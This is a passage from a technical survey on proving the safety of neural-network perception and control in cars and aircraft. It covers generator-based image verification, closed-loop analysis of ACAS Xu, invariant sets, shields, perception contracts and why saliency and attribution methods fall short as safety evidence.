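A generator makes it possible to state the correct answer without a label. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues studied a network that uses images from a wing-mounted camera to help steer a taxiing aircraft. The aircraft's situation $s$ consists of its distance from the centre line and its heading error. They trained a second network, the generator $g$, to produce the image that the camera would take in a given situation. Two further inputs $z$ account for differences between images taken in the same situation.

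Joined together, the generator and the perception network form a single network with four inputs, and the truth is now one of them. An engineer can therefore write a property such as

$$|f(g(s, z)) - s| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } s \in S \text{ and } z \in Z$$

which means that the estimated position and heading are off by at most $\delta$ for every picture the generator can draw in those situations. Katz and colleagues went further and checked whether the aircraft stays on the runway, which requires following it over time.

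They had to simplify a great deal. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) reports that they shrank the flight simulator's pictures from 200 by 360 pixels in colour to 8 by 16 in grey, and replaced the generator with a smaller network that copies it. The proof therefore applies to a network that imitates a generator, which itself imitates a simulator. It does not cover a wet runway if the generator never draws one.

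The newest work of this kind, *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), is about emergency braking. It uses 32-by-32-pixel images from the driving simulator CARLA, in which a car approaches a stationary obstacle. Akinwande and colleagues divide the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and check whether the car always stops in time from each one. Cai, Fan and Bak had left 38 per cent of the cells undecided. Akinwande and colleagues decided all 10,000 in 1,043 hours of graphics-processor time, proving 6,536 safe and finding an unsafe run in each of the other 3,464.

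A verifier can decide every cell even if the generated pictures are poor, as they were here. On a similarity scale where 1 means a perfect match, the generator scored 0.449 against simulator frames that were not in its training data. It reproduced the average brightness but not the structure of the scene. Akinwande and colleagues therefore also built a better generator for colour pictures, with only 29,000 parameters, which scored 0.823. Its extra inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting, unlike the noise inputs of the earlier generators, so an engineer can tell which conditions a proof covers. With the new generator, they had proved 4,677 cells safe and 3,498 unsafe, but had not yet analysed most of the rest.

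They acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera it replaces. In principle, a margin could provide one. If every real picture taken in situation $s$ differs by at most $\eta$ per pixel from some generated picture $g(s, z)$, a proof that covers everything within $\eta$ of the generated pictures also covers the real ones. But the colour generator's root-mean-square error is 0.118. Even if the pixel values run from −1 to 1, that is about 15 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, and $\eta$ would have to allow for the worst pixel of the worst picture. α,β-CROWN could certify only 35 per cent of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 8 steps, even for a network trained to be certifiable.

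The choice of perception network also affects how much can be verified. In ten hours of computing, Akinwande and colleagues verified 120 cells with a simple network of 98,000 parameters, but only 10 with a network of 1.73 million parameters that uses attention, the comparison step found in transformers. The simple network was easier to verify but less accurate, with an average error of 0.38 metres in judging the distance, compared with 0.17 metres for the larger one.

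When only a few numbers vary, the proofs can be routine. Nine of the 13 tools in the competition solved all 60 taxiing instances, which test whether a simpler formula approximates the controller closely enough. Most of the properties were false in the vehicle-distance benchmark, which has networks of up to 68 million parameters. The verifier there checks an image generator together with the network that reads the distance from its image, so either may be at fault when a property fails. As *Generate and Verify* notes, engineers can feed a counterexample to the generator and see the exact image on which the system fails.

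### Weather and other shifts

Geometry can't describe how fog or snow changes a picture, so the developers of the verifier Marabou proposed a benchmark in which a network learns the change from examples. The network takes a clean picture and a few numbers that describe the change, and produces the altered picture. The verifier then checks whether a classifier gives the right answer for every altered picture the network produces from numbers within a set range.

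Six tools solved all 72 instances, on networks of 342,000 to 855,000 parameters, but the image change in these instances is a slant applied to handwritten digits. Slanting a picture has a simple formula, so anyone can compare the learned slant with the exact one. Fog is learned because it has no such formula, which also means that nobody can check in the same way whether the network has learned it properly.

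*CAMUS* proposes including a simulator in the specification. The simulator draws fog and pedestrians by explicit rules, which supply the missing definition, since a pedestrian can be defined as anything the simulator draws as one. A proof would then cover every scene the simulator can produce. Engineers would have to describe the simulator's own procedures formally, at least in part, which *CAMUS* leaves to later work. The proof also would not account for differences between simulated and real pedestrians.

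### Concepts in place of pixels

Engineers would find it more natural to write rules such as "if the network answers 'truck', the picture should look more like wheels than like ears". Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) check rules of this form in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, using CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures. CLIP turns each picture and each text into a vector of 512 numbers, and the two vectors point in similar directions when the text fits the picture.

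The classifier they examine, ResNet18, also represents each picture internally as a list of 512 numbers, $e(x)$. They fit a linear map, with weights $M$ and constants $d$, from this list to CLIP's. The strength of a concept $c$ in a picture is then

$$\cos\left(M e(x) + d,\; q_c\right)$$

where $q_c$ is the average of CLIP's lists for captions such as "a photo of a metallic object". ResNet18's last step, from the 512 numbers to ten classes, is linear too. The whole check therefore reduces to linear conditions, and each one takes a few seconds at most.

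It is so fast because it skips most of the network. The proof covers the last layer, with about 5,000 weights, and treats everything before it as a black box. The set $X$ is a box around the internal values of known pictures, and whether a new picture lands inside the box is an open question. The word "wheels" means whatever CLIP and the linear map make of it. Mangal and colleagues say as much, and they tested the concepts statistically, mostly with good results. But they also show a picture of a plane that CLIP recognised and ResNet18 took for a ship. When they passed ResNet18's internal values through the map, the result was a ship again, so the concept check had the same error as the classifier it was supposed to examine. And a proof of the truck rule would not show that the object is a truck. (Whether such internal concepts can serve as explanations is a separate matter.)

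*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses a second trained network to define the concept. If $r$ is a reference network for pedestrians, the property could be "whenever $r$ detects a pedestrian, $f$ does too". This fits a suggestion in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that a specification need not use a conventional specification language, as long as it formally defines a set. Regulators or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV could publish the reference networks. A proof would then show that the car's network detects every pedestrian the reference network detects, but it would not cover pedestrians whom both miss. If the reference network were good enough to serve as the standard, a manufacturer might also install it instead of $f$.

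More recent proposals use vision-language models differently. *Fighting AI with AI* (2025) uses them to help engineers test, debug and monitor perception networks in human terms, but this does not prove anything about the networks. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes using them to turn a scene into an explicit description of its objects, which conventional verification tools can analyze. The proof then starts from the description, so it does not account for a pedestrian the description omits.

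### Object detectors

A detector like SMIRK's must locate objects as well as classify them, and no single output corresponds to "the pedestrian". The reduced YOLO network in the competition proposes five boxes for each of 169 parts of the picture, 845 in all. The property to be proved is that, under any small change to the picture, at least one box still detects the same object with enough confidence.

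This is closer to what a braking system needs than plain classification is. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 instances, and no tool refuted any. But the property allows any number of extra boxes around objects that don't exist, so it doesn't rule out ghost braking. The images also have less than 1 per cent as many pixels as SMIRK's.

Results were worse in the traffic-sign detector benchmark, whose networks have about 100,000 parameters. Although only two numbers vary, 28 of the 39 properties are false. A Collins Aerospace network with 1.8 million parameters has the largest input in the competition, at 1.2 million values, slightly more than SMIRK's camera would deliver in colour. Four tools refuted all six of its properties. Six properties are too few to estimate a rate, and Ladner and colleagues do not describe the benchmark, but its results provide no evidence that proofs succeed at this size.

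### Could perception ever be specified well enough?

Bensalem and colleagues think that existing methods cannot deliver provable guarantees for systems like these, because specifications are unavailable, failures are easy to find, and a perfect network for a real-world task probably doesn't exist. They recommend instead proving statistical bounds on how often the network fails.

Other approaches need much less than a definition of a pedestrian. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) describes perception contracts, in which engineers assume a limit on the error of a camera-based estimate and prove that the rest of the system is safe for every error within that limit. In the earlier example of two cars at 30 metres per second, the safe gap was 103 metres. If the contract allows the measured gap to be wrong by up to 5 metres, the car has to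 start braking at a measured 108 metres, and the proof still holds without anyone having to define a car in terms of pixels.

Contracts suit quantities such as distance better than yes-or-no questions, because a few extra metres can make up for a small error in distance but not for a missed pedestrian. Even for distance, showing that the error stays within 5 metres takes measurements on real images. The 2025 paper accounts for this by nesting one probability inside another. The system is safe with a certain probability if the camera's true behaviour belongs to an assumed set of possibilities, and data from the place of use give a certain confidence that it does.

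The two camps are close here, since both rely on a statistical claim about the camera. They disagree about how much of the remaining argument can be proved and whether anyone can establish the statistical claim firmly enough. By the conformal bound described earlier, it takes about ten million independent images from the conditions of use to show that fewer than one image in ten million breaks a contract.

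Redundant sensors could lower that burden, but multiplying their miss rates overstates the benefit if both sensors tend to fail in fog, as the function and the cage do in the earlier example. A computer that compares two sensors while the car is driving and reacts when they disagree is also a runtime monitor, so this approach makes perception safer by keeping a kind of safety cage.

A sceptic should reconsider if a proof over generated images also held for a real camera. A convincing test would fix the generator and the margin $\eta$ before an independent team collected pictures in other places and seasons. If almost none of the pictures fell outside the margin, and a verifier could still prove the property with that margin over most of the operational domain, the lack of a formula for pedestrians would matter much less.

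These specifications can be tested without new theory. One could start the simulated car in the cells that Akinwande and colleagues proved safe and let it drive on CARLA's own camera frames, under the conditions the proof covers. A collision would show that the proof does not carry over even to the simulator whose images trained the generator. The evidence against contracts would be errors that exceed the agreed limit for many frames in a row, or in the camera and the second sensor at the same moment.

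## Can a learned controller be proved safe for every state it may reach?

Many controllers read only a few measured numbers, so engineers can state which outputs are acceptable for each input, which nobody can do for camera images. Controllers are still hard to prove safe because each command changes the situation the next one has to deal with, and a series of commands that all look reasonable can end in a collision.

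### Ten properties of a collision-avoidance system

Researchers have studied this problem most closely on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system under development for unmanned aircraft. Once a second it selects one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). Its designers calculated the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that this table exceeds 2 gigabytes even after thinning by a factor of about 180. A current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

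Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table. Seven numbers describe an encounter. Two of them, the previous advisory (five values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values), determine which of 45 networks is used. That network takes the other five as inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two speeds. Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters, so all 45 fit into about 2.4 megabytes in single precision. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (Kuper, Katz and colleagues, 2018) reports that the developers used many small networks because of hardware constraints, and that this happened to make proofs easier too.

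In 2017, the team that proved the verification problem NP-complete also published ten properties of these networks and tried to verify them with its own tool, Reluplex. Ladner and colleagues report that the original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition ran 186 checks, each limited to 116 seconds. It checked four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each.

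One property requires the network to command a turn whenever the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A network could satisfy it by commanding a left turn one second and a right turn the next, and the aircraft would still fly more or less straight into the intruder. The other properties have the same limitation, because each describes a single run of the network and leaves out how the aircraft moves. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues included some of the physics by using the aircraft's motion to derive the regions in which each advisory is safe. They then used Reluplex to check whether a network ever issues an advisory outside its safe region.

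### What happened when the loop was closed

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analyses the networks and the aircraft together. The analysis favours the system by assuming that the sensors are perfect, the intruder flies straight at constant speed, and the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and at once. It counts a collision when the two aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and at the same altitude.

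They worked backwards from all possible collisions, which they divided into 1,267,200 cells. For each cell, they calculated the states one second earlier that could have led there and kept only those in which the networks would have issued the necessary command. They repeated this step until no states were left or the intruder was beyond the system's range of about ten nautical miles. To keep the number of network runs finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks.

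The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the collisions that were replayed without the rounding still occurred. In one, a faster intruder approaches from behind and the aircraft is already moving out of its path, but the network turns it back into that path. In another, the advisory flips from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder passes from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range.

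Random testing is a poor way to find such cases. With both aircraft at the same altitude, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions in 1.5 million simulated encounters. When the vertical separation was changing, they found about one collision in 20 million encounters.

Bak and Tran proved safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, and the proof took 32 minutes. But 1,000 feet per second is about 1,100 km/h, faster than an airliner cruises, and at 964 feet per second the original networks allow a collision. The proof also covers only the version with rounded inputs. A manufacturer could build the rounding into the product. The method would then work for networks of any size, because it only runs the network and doesn't analyse its layers. A bigger problem is that the analysis checks for collisions only once a second, and two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second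 cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second. Bak and Tran say known methods could extend the proof to the time between checks by enlarging the sets of states.

### Keeping part of the table

Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, avoided the physics by using the table itself as the specification. The table is part of the aviation standard, so a network that always gives the same advice meets the same requirement. They divided the input space into boxes with table entries at the corners and checked for each box $B$ that

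$$\text{advisories}_{\,\text{network}}(B) \subseteq \text{advisories}_{\,\text{table}}(B)$$

The network must give only advice that the table gives for that box, at every point inside the box. A fast but incomplete verifier ran first, and slower, complete verifiers then ran for two to three days on the boxes it left undecided.

The design keeps the original table entries for every box where the check failed. In flight, a small program looks up whether the current state lies in one of those boxes and, if so, uses the table instead of the network. Christensen and colleagues report about 95 per cent agreement between the network and the table in this design, and say the retained entries take up less than 0.2 megabytes.

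The lookup resembles a safety cage, since it can override the network. But it doesn't have to detect errors during the flight, because the engineers already know every box in which the network might deviate from the table. The lookup can't correct a mistake in the table or detect a faulty sensor. The published proof also covers only 304,000 boxes, with both speeds fixed and no vertical separation, whereas the full input space has about 37 billion.

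Christensen and colleagues tried a simpler version on two open-source relatives of the system, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. They ran the networks on every grid point of the tables, about 2.2 million and 36.5 million points, and stored the correct advisory wherever a network was wrong. The networks in the best designs were right on at least 97 per cent of the points. Together, the networks and stored corrections were nearly a thousand times smaller than the table for turns and more than ten times smaller than the one for climbs and descents.

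This needs no verifier, but the guarantee holds only at the grid points. In the turning system, 32 distances cover 56,000 feet, so neighbouring points are about 1,800 feet apart on average. An aircraft is nearly always between points, where the system must either round to a grid point or rely on an unproved output.

### Following the loop forward

Most work on controllers has no table to compare with and has to follow the physics. Reachability analysis starts from a set of states $R_0$, bounds the commands that the network $f$ can give anywhere in it, and moves the whole set forward by one control period. If $F$ describes the motion, each new set must satisfy

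$$R_{k+1} \supseteq \{\,F(x, f(x)) : x \in R_k\,\}$$

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) defines the safety problem for ACAS Xu as checking that the sets of reachable states contain no unsafe state up to a chosen time limit. These sets are usually somewhat too large, because exact ones are hard to compute, and each step adds to the excess from the last.

That makes small starting sets and short time limits attractive. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of an annual friendly competition for such loops, with four tools and 12 benchmarks. In the cruise-control benchmark, the car in front suddenly slows down, and the task is to prove that the car behind keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds. The starting speeds vary by only 0.2 metres per second. In another benchmark, a cart on a spring has to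 stay within limits for 20 seconds, starting from a set in which each of its four state variables varies by 0.1.

Covering a wide range of conditions takes far more computing. Bak and Tran cite a forward analysis of a simplified horizontal collision-avoidance system that took 227 processor hours with both speeds fixed. But that analysis could allow for sensor error, inexact turns and a slow pilot, which Bak and Tran's own analysis left out.

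A proof for five seconds may also fail to extend to six. Suppose $x$ is a car's distance in metres from the centre of its lane, and the car is safe while $x$ lies between −1 and 1. In each step the controller adds a correction $u$, and wind and bumps add a disturbance $d$:

$$x_{\text{next}} = x + u + d$$

The controller is a network, and a verifier has proved that its output is always within 0.1 of $-0.5x$. If the car is at most $r$ from the centre and the disturbance is at most $D$, the next distance is at most

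$$0.5\,r + 0.1 + D$$

Suppose the car starts within 0.2 metres of the centre, with disturbances of up to 0.45. The limits on its distance from the centre over the next three steps are 0.65, 0.875 and 0.9875 metres, all of which are safe, but the fourth is 1.04 metres, which is outside the lane. An analysis that stopped after three steps would correctly prove those steps safe but miss that the car can leave its lane on the fourth.

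### Sets that the system never leaves

The alternative is to look for an invariant set, one that the system cannot leave once it is inside. For the whole interval from −1 to 1, $r = 1$, and with disturbances of up to 0.4 the next distance is at most $0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1$. The car is therefore still in the interval after one step, and the same argument applies to every later step, so this one calculation proves safety for a trip of any length.

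With disturbances of up to 0.6, the argument fails. At $x = 1$ the network may output −0.4, so the car can reach $1 - 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2$. Even with an output of exactly −0.5, the car could reach 1.1. A wider interval, from −1.4 to 1.4, would be invariant if the network stayed as accurate there, but if the lane ends at 1, the car could still leave it.

For systems with more variables, engineers describe the set by a function $h$, called a barrier certificate, that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. The certificate has to meet two conditions for every permitted disturbance:

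$$h(x) \ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; x \text{ is safe}, \qquad\quad h(x) \ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; h(x_{\text{next}}) \ge 0$$

In the lane example, $h(x) = 1 - |x|$ works. A system that starts with $h(x) \ge 0$ then stays safe indefinitely, and the verifier only has to check one step, so the excess from earlier steps never builds up. Finding $h$ is the hard part. For the pendulum in the simplex experiment, the ellipsoid played the role of $h$ for the baseline controller.

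Researchers increasingly train a second neural network to serve as $h$. Nobody has to trust this network, because the proof checks the two conditions regardless of how $h$ was produced. The cersyve benchmark, described by Ladner and colleagues, uses this approach for nine control tasks with two to six state variables. Each problem combines the controller, the equations of motion and the certificate $h$ into a single network, and the verifier must decide whether both conditions hold everywhere in a bounded state space. This is a much stronger requirement than local robustness around a few test images.

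A Lyapunov function $V$ adds a guarantee of progress. It measures roughly the distance from a target state and must shrink at every step, so every set of the form $V(x) < c$ is invariant and the system approaches its target. In the lane example without disturbances, $V(x) = x^2$ shrinks as long as the car is more than 0.2 metres from the centre. Closer in, the network's error of 0.1 can outweigh its correction. The competition's LSNC-ReLU benchmark requires proofs about rings, $c_1 < V(x) < c_2$, for a small flying robot with a neural controller. The benchmark replaces the robot's equations of motion with a network trained to approximate them, because many verifiers cannot handle sines and cosines. A proof therefore applies to the original equations only if it also accounts for the approximation error.

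### Prove it in advance or enforce it on the road

Once there is a certificate, there are two ways to use it. In the lane example with disturbances of up to 0.4, a command keeps the car in the safe interval exactly when

$$|x + u| \le 0.6$$

An engineer can prove in advance that the network's commands always satisfy this condition, as they do here. Alternatively, a program in the car can test each command and replace a bad one with the nearest permitted value. Such a program, called a shield or safety filter, leaves the network in control, unlike a simplex switch.

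*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) shows the same choice for realistic systems. It starts from a control envelope, a rule that specifies which commands are permitted in each state. Other researchers have already proved such envelopes safe for unlimited time in systems including cruise control and collision avoidance, using a logic that handles programs and differential equations together. An existing tool turns the envelope into a formula that decides whether a given command is permitted. This formula could run in the vehicle as a shield. The paper instead searches the invariant set for a state in which the network's command violates the formula, and proves that if no such state exists, the network inherits the envelope's guarantee for unlimited time.

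The formulas contain products and squares, such as the square of the speed in a braking distance, but the fastest verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore bound each nonlinear term above and below with linear pieces, run an ordinary verifier, and check every apparent counterexample against the exact formula.

They applied the method to networks with 270 hidden units that output climb or descend advisories for a pilot. They considered only intruders in level flight and, like earlier researchers, left out the advisory "clear of conflict". Of the eight networks, one for each previous advisory, they proved two safe in about 20 minutes each. For the other six, which are unsafe, they listed every region that contains counterexamples, between 5,259 and 49,428 per network. In one counterexample, the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, the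 network outputs an advisory to descend, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. If the intruder can also climb or descend, even the two networks proved safe for level flight have counterexamples.

Both the ACAS Xu networks and these vertical ones looked good enough to become standard research examples, but closed-loop analysis showed that both were unsafe. The successful proofs apply only under narrow conditions. On this evidence, a learned collision-avoidance system still needs an output check. However, the networks were early prototypes, and their developers had trained them to imitate a table rather than to satisfy a certificate. Teuber and colleagues suggest using their list of counterexamples for retraining, which might give better results.

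The two uses of a certificate share some assumptions and differ in others.

| Assumption | Proof in advance | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| The model of the motion and the limit on disturbances are right | needed | needed |
| The measured state is accurate | needed | needed |
| The network in the vehicle is the one in the proof | needed | not needed |
| The network is small enough to verify | needed | not needed |
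| The shield's software is correct and fast enough | not needed | needed |
| Every state in the set has a permitted command | follows from the proof | needs a separate proof |

A shield could also use the same certificate to keep the car in its lane under disturbances of up to 0.6, for which the lane controller could not be proved safe. The shield would enforce $|x + u| \le 0.4$. At the edge of the lane, it would change the network's steering command from −0.5 to −0.6, which would keep the car in the lane provided the steering can deliver that much. However, the shield would intervene often near the edge, even though the network was already steering in the right direction.

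### When the vehicle differs from the model

The top row of the table matters most because neither use of the certificate protects against a wrong model. Suppose the real car drifts and follows $x_{\text{next}} = 1.2x + u + d$. At the edge of the lane, where $x = 1$, the network outputs −0.4, a shield allows it, and a disturbance of 0.4 takes the car to 1.2, which is outside the lane.

Engineers can treat such a mismatch as part of the disturbance. Here the drift adds at most 0.2 metres inside the lane, which leaves 0.2 of the original 0.4 metres for wind and bumps. The limit then means that the car's next position is never more than 0.4 metres from the model's prediction. Because this is a claim about a physical vehicle, the evidence for it has to come from measurements. No finite number of test drives can prove that the limit is high enough, although a long drive can show that it is too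 low.

Rare disturbances are easy to miss in tests. Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer an airship in changing winds. It performed very well on average, but their analysis showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space, because an unlikely sequence of gusts could make it fail.

The two approaches differ when a gust exceeds the limit. Suppose a disturbance of 0.5 pushes the car from 1 to 1.1. A shield that still applies the rule $|x + u| \le 0.6$ at 1.1 will steer the car back, but the network's behaviour there is unproved because its proof covered only the interval from −1 to 1. The remedy is to extend the proof to a wider interval. If the network stays within 0.1 of $-0.5x$ out to 1.4, a car 1.4 from the centre will be at most 1.2 away after one step with gusts within the limit and 1.1 after two, and will keep moving back towards the safe interval.

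The car can also check the model as it drives by comparing its predicted position with its measured position at every step. The comparison takes one subtraction and needs no information about the network. But it is another runtime monitor, and it needs a fallback for when the difference becomes too large.

Little of the evidence comes from real hardware. Engineers have flight-tested the table version of a related system for small drones, but the closed-loop results for neural networks described here all come from mathematical models of flight. The pendulum and the rover of Nesti and colleagues ran on hardware, but with their cages switched on. To test directly whether a proof can replace the cage, engineers could run a proved controller on such a machine with a cage that records when it would have intervened but cannot act. They would learn from each recorded case which assumption had failed.

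### Contracts with an unproved camera

A lane controller that has been proved safe still needs a measurement of $x$, which in a car often comes from a camera with its own learned function. With the perception contracts described earlier, engineers assume a limit on the camera's error. This is a form of assume-guarantee reasoning, in which they examine each part of a system separately, under stated assumptions about the rest.

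In the lane example, let the camera's estimate of $x$ be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$. Since the controller halves its input, it halves the error too, and the interval from −1 to 1 remains invariant if

$$0.5 + 0.1 + 0.5\,\varepsilon + D \le 1$$

If wind and bumps contribute at most 0.3, the formula allows a camera error of up to 0.2 metres. The network then has to be accurate for inputs of up to 1.2, because the camera may report that value for a car at the edge. Reducing the network's error from 0.1 to 0.05 would raise the allowed camera error from 0.2 to 0.3 metres.

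The contract has to hold at every step. If the car is at the edge of the lane and the camera-based estimate puts it in the centre for a single step, the controller hardly steers, and the car can be 1.4 metres out one step later. An average error of 0.05 metres would not rule this out.

In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) work through a contract for a yes-or-no judgement. In their example, a car must stop within three seconds when a traffic light turns red. The contract for the brakes and the vehicle is that the car stops within three seconds of the network reporting "red", which conventional tools can verify. For the network, they group training images that lie close together and share a label, then use a verifier to try to prove that the network gives that label to every image in the region around each group.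 The regions where the proof succeeds make up the network's contract.

The region method produced 177 proved regions for ACAS Xu, starting from about 2.7 million inputs with known answers. In 125 of them the network always gives the right advisory, and in the other 52 it never gives one particular wrong advisory. Such regions might eventually cover a useful part of the input space when the input is five measured numbers, as in ACAS Xu, but for camera images they would have the same weakness as local robustness.

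Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore keep runtime guards that detect inputs outside the proved regions and trigger a fail-safe action.

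## What would an explanation method have to show to count as safety evidence?

When nobody can write a specification, or a verifier can't finish the proof, engineers may hope to learn how the network arrives at its outputs. If they could establish that SMIRK brakes because of a person's outline and not a shadow on the road, they might be willing to supervise it less closely. Many methods are meant to provide such explanations, but most serve purposes other than a safety argument.

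One purpose of an explanation is to help an operator decide whether to rely on a particular output, though emergency braking leaves no time for that. Another is to help developers find faults. *PhaseWin* (2026), for example, takes images that a network misclassified and searches for the parts that support the correct class but that the network underused. An unreliable explanation can still be useful here, because the developer can check each suspected fault by running the network.

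Explanations bear on whether a cage can be removed only when they are used as evidence in a safety case. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) stresses that collecting evidence is not enough, because the argument has to show how each item contributes to safety. An explanation therefore belongs in a safety case only if it supports a particular claim, such as "the car brakes whenever the gap is too short", for all the inputs the claim covers, including inputs nobody has tried. A convincing but wrong explanation could lead an assessor to approve removing a cage that the car needed.

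### Scores for each input

Feature attribution, the most widely used kind of explanation, gives each input a score for its contribution to the output. Suppose a car brakes if its radar reports an object ($x_1 = 1$) and at least one of two cameras reports a pedestrian ($x_2 = 1$ or $x_3 = 1$):

$$f = x_1 \text{ and } (x_2 \text{ or } x_3)$$

All three sensors report something, so the input is (1, 1, 1) and the car brakes. SHAP, a popular attribution method, is based on switching the inputs from a baseline to their actual values one at a time and averaging each input's effect over all possible orders. Three inputs can be switched in six orders. If the baseline is all zeros, switching on the radar triggers the brake in four of them, and switching on each camera does so in one. The radar therefore scores 2/3 and each camera scores 1/6.

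These scores are correct, but the weighted sum $g = (4x_1 + x_2 + x_3)/6$ also gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. If one camera fails, $f$ stays at 1, while $g$ drops to 5/6. An engineer therefore can't tell from the scores whether the system tolerates the loss of a camera.

A common way to explain an image model's output is to draw a saliency map from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the network's trained weights. They replaced the weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps with the originals. The plain gradient maps changed, and so did those from GradCAM, which uses the network's last image-processing layer. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced nearly the same maps no matter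 how many layers were randomized. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorize which label went with each training image. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the digits. Judging maps by eye was also risky for some other methods. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one, still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers randomized several layers, although the signs of the scores no longer matched the originals.

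Later work qualified these findings but did not establish the maps as safety evidence. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of the weight test depend on the images. Guided backpropagation passed on tasks where each picture contained several objects but only one determined the label. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended both tests to object detectors, the kind of network SMIRK uses. But passing shows only that a map depends on what the network learned, and the map may still misrepresent how the network uses it.

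A more demanding test changes the inputs with high scores and checks whether the output responds as predicted. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several versions, which are not equivalent. One removes the highest-scoring inputs and measures how far the output falls, while another keeps only those inputs and measures how much of the output remains. The choice matters even for the three sensors. Removing either camera alone has no effect, which suggests that the cameras are irrelevant, but removing both stops the car from braking.

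A method can also do well on such a test for the wrong reason. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) found that methods that directly optimise a standard test score can get leading results through internal computations that the original image does not support. Attribution scores can also fail to show the direction of a feature's effect, which matters in a braking system because it determines whether a change leads to more braking or less. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 internal features with the effect of changing each feature. The scores had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effect, but no significant correlation with its direction.

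Theory suggests that better engineering won't fix this. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods whose scores add up to the difference between the output and its baseline value, and which score inputs separately when their effects don't interact. SHAP and integrated gradients both qualify. For networks of realistic complexity, such methods can be no better than random guessing at inferring how the output responds to a change in an input. With a single input, the reason is easy to see. Take

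$$p(x) = x, \qquad q(x) = 3x - 2x^2$$

Both $p$ and $q$ rise from 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, so both get a score of 1. But if $x$ increases slightly from 1, $p$ goes up and $q$ goes down. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that one can answer such questions better by running the model many times on altered inputs.

Retraining can also change how an explanation ranks the inputs. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when inputs are correlated, no ranking by importance can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and free of ties all at once. If retraining can produce two good models that rely on the inputs in opposite orders, a ranking that fits one does not fit the other. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68 per cent showed such instability. Averaging the scores of at least 25 models brings reversals below 1 per cent,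 but it means reporting ties.

However, the averaged ranking describes 25 models, and a car runs only one. If the retrained network relies on different inputs, a faithful explanation has to change too. A safety case therefore needs a stable guarantee more than it needs a stable ranking.

### Explanations that come with a proof

Kwiatkowska and Zhang, in *When to Trust AI*, contrast attribution scores, which are heuristic estimates, with explanations that identify inputs which logically imply the decision. A set $S$ of inputs is sufficient if fixing them fixes the output:

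$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } x'_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \in S$$

A sufficient set of inputs is minimal if dropping any input would make it insufficient. When all three sensors report 1, the radar and the first camera form a minimal sufficient set, because the car then brakes whatever the second camera reports. The radar and the second camera form another. The radar alone is not enough, and neither are the two cameras without it. Unlike the SHAP scores, these two sets show that the car can lose either camera and still brake.

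*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) finds such sets for neural networks using one verifier query per input. On the sensor example, it first lets the radar vary. The input (0, 1, 1) stops the braking, so the radar stays in the set. Next it lets the first camera vary, which doesn't affect the braking, so it removes that camera from the set. Finally it lets both cameras vary, finds that (1, 0, 0) stops the braking, and keeps the second camera. If it had tested the second camera before the first, it would have kept the first instead. The two counterexamples also show a developer which input changes would reverse the decision.

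For images, VeriX lets each free pixel change by at most $\varepsilon$. In one example, the explanation of a handwritten "2" includes dark background pixels as well as the strokes, because whitening those background pixels could turn the digit into something else. An attribution method that selects whole segments would probably have left the background out.

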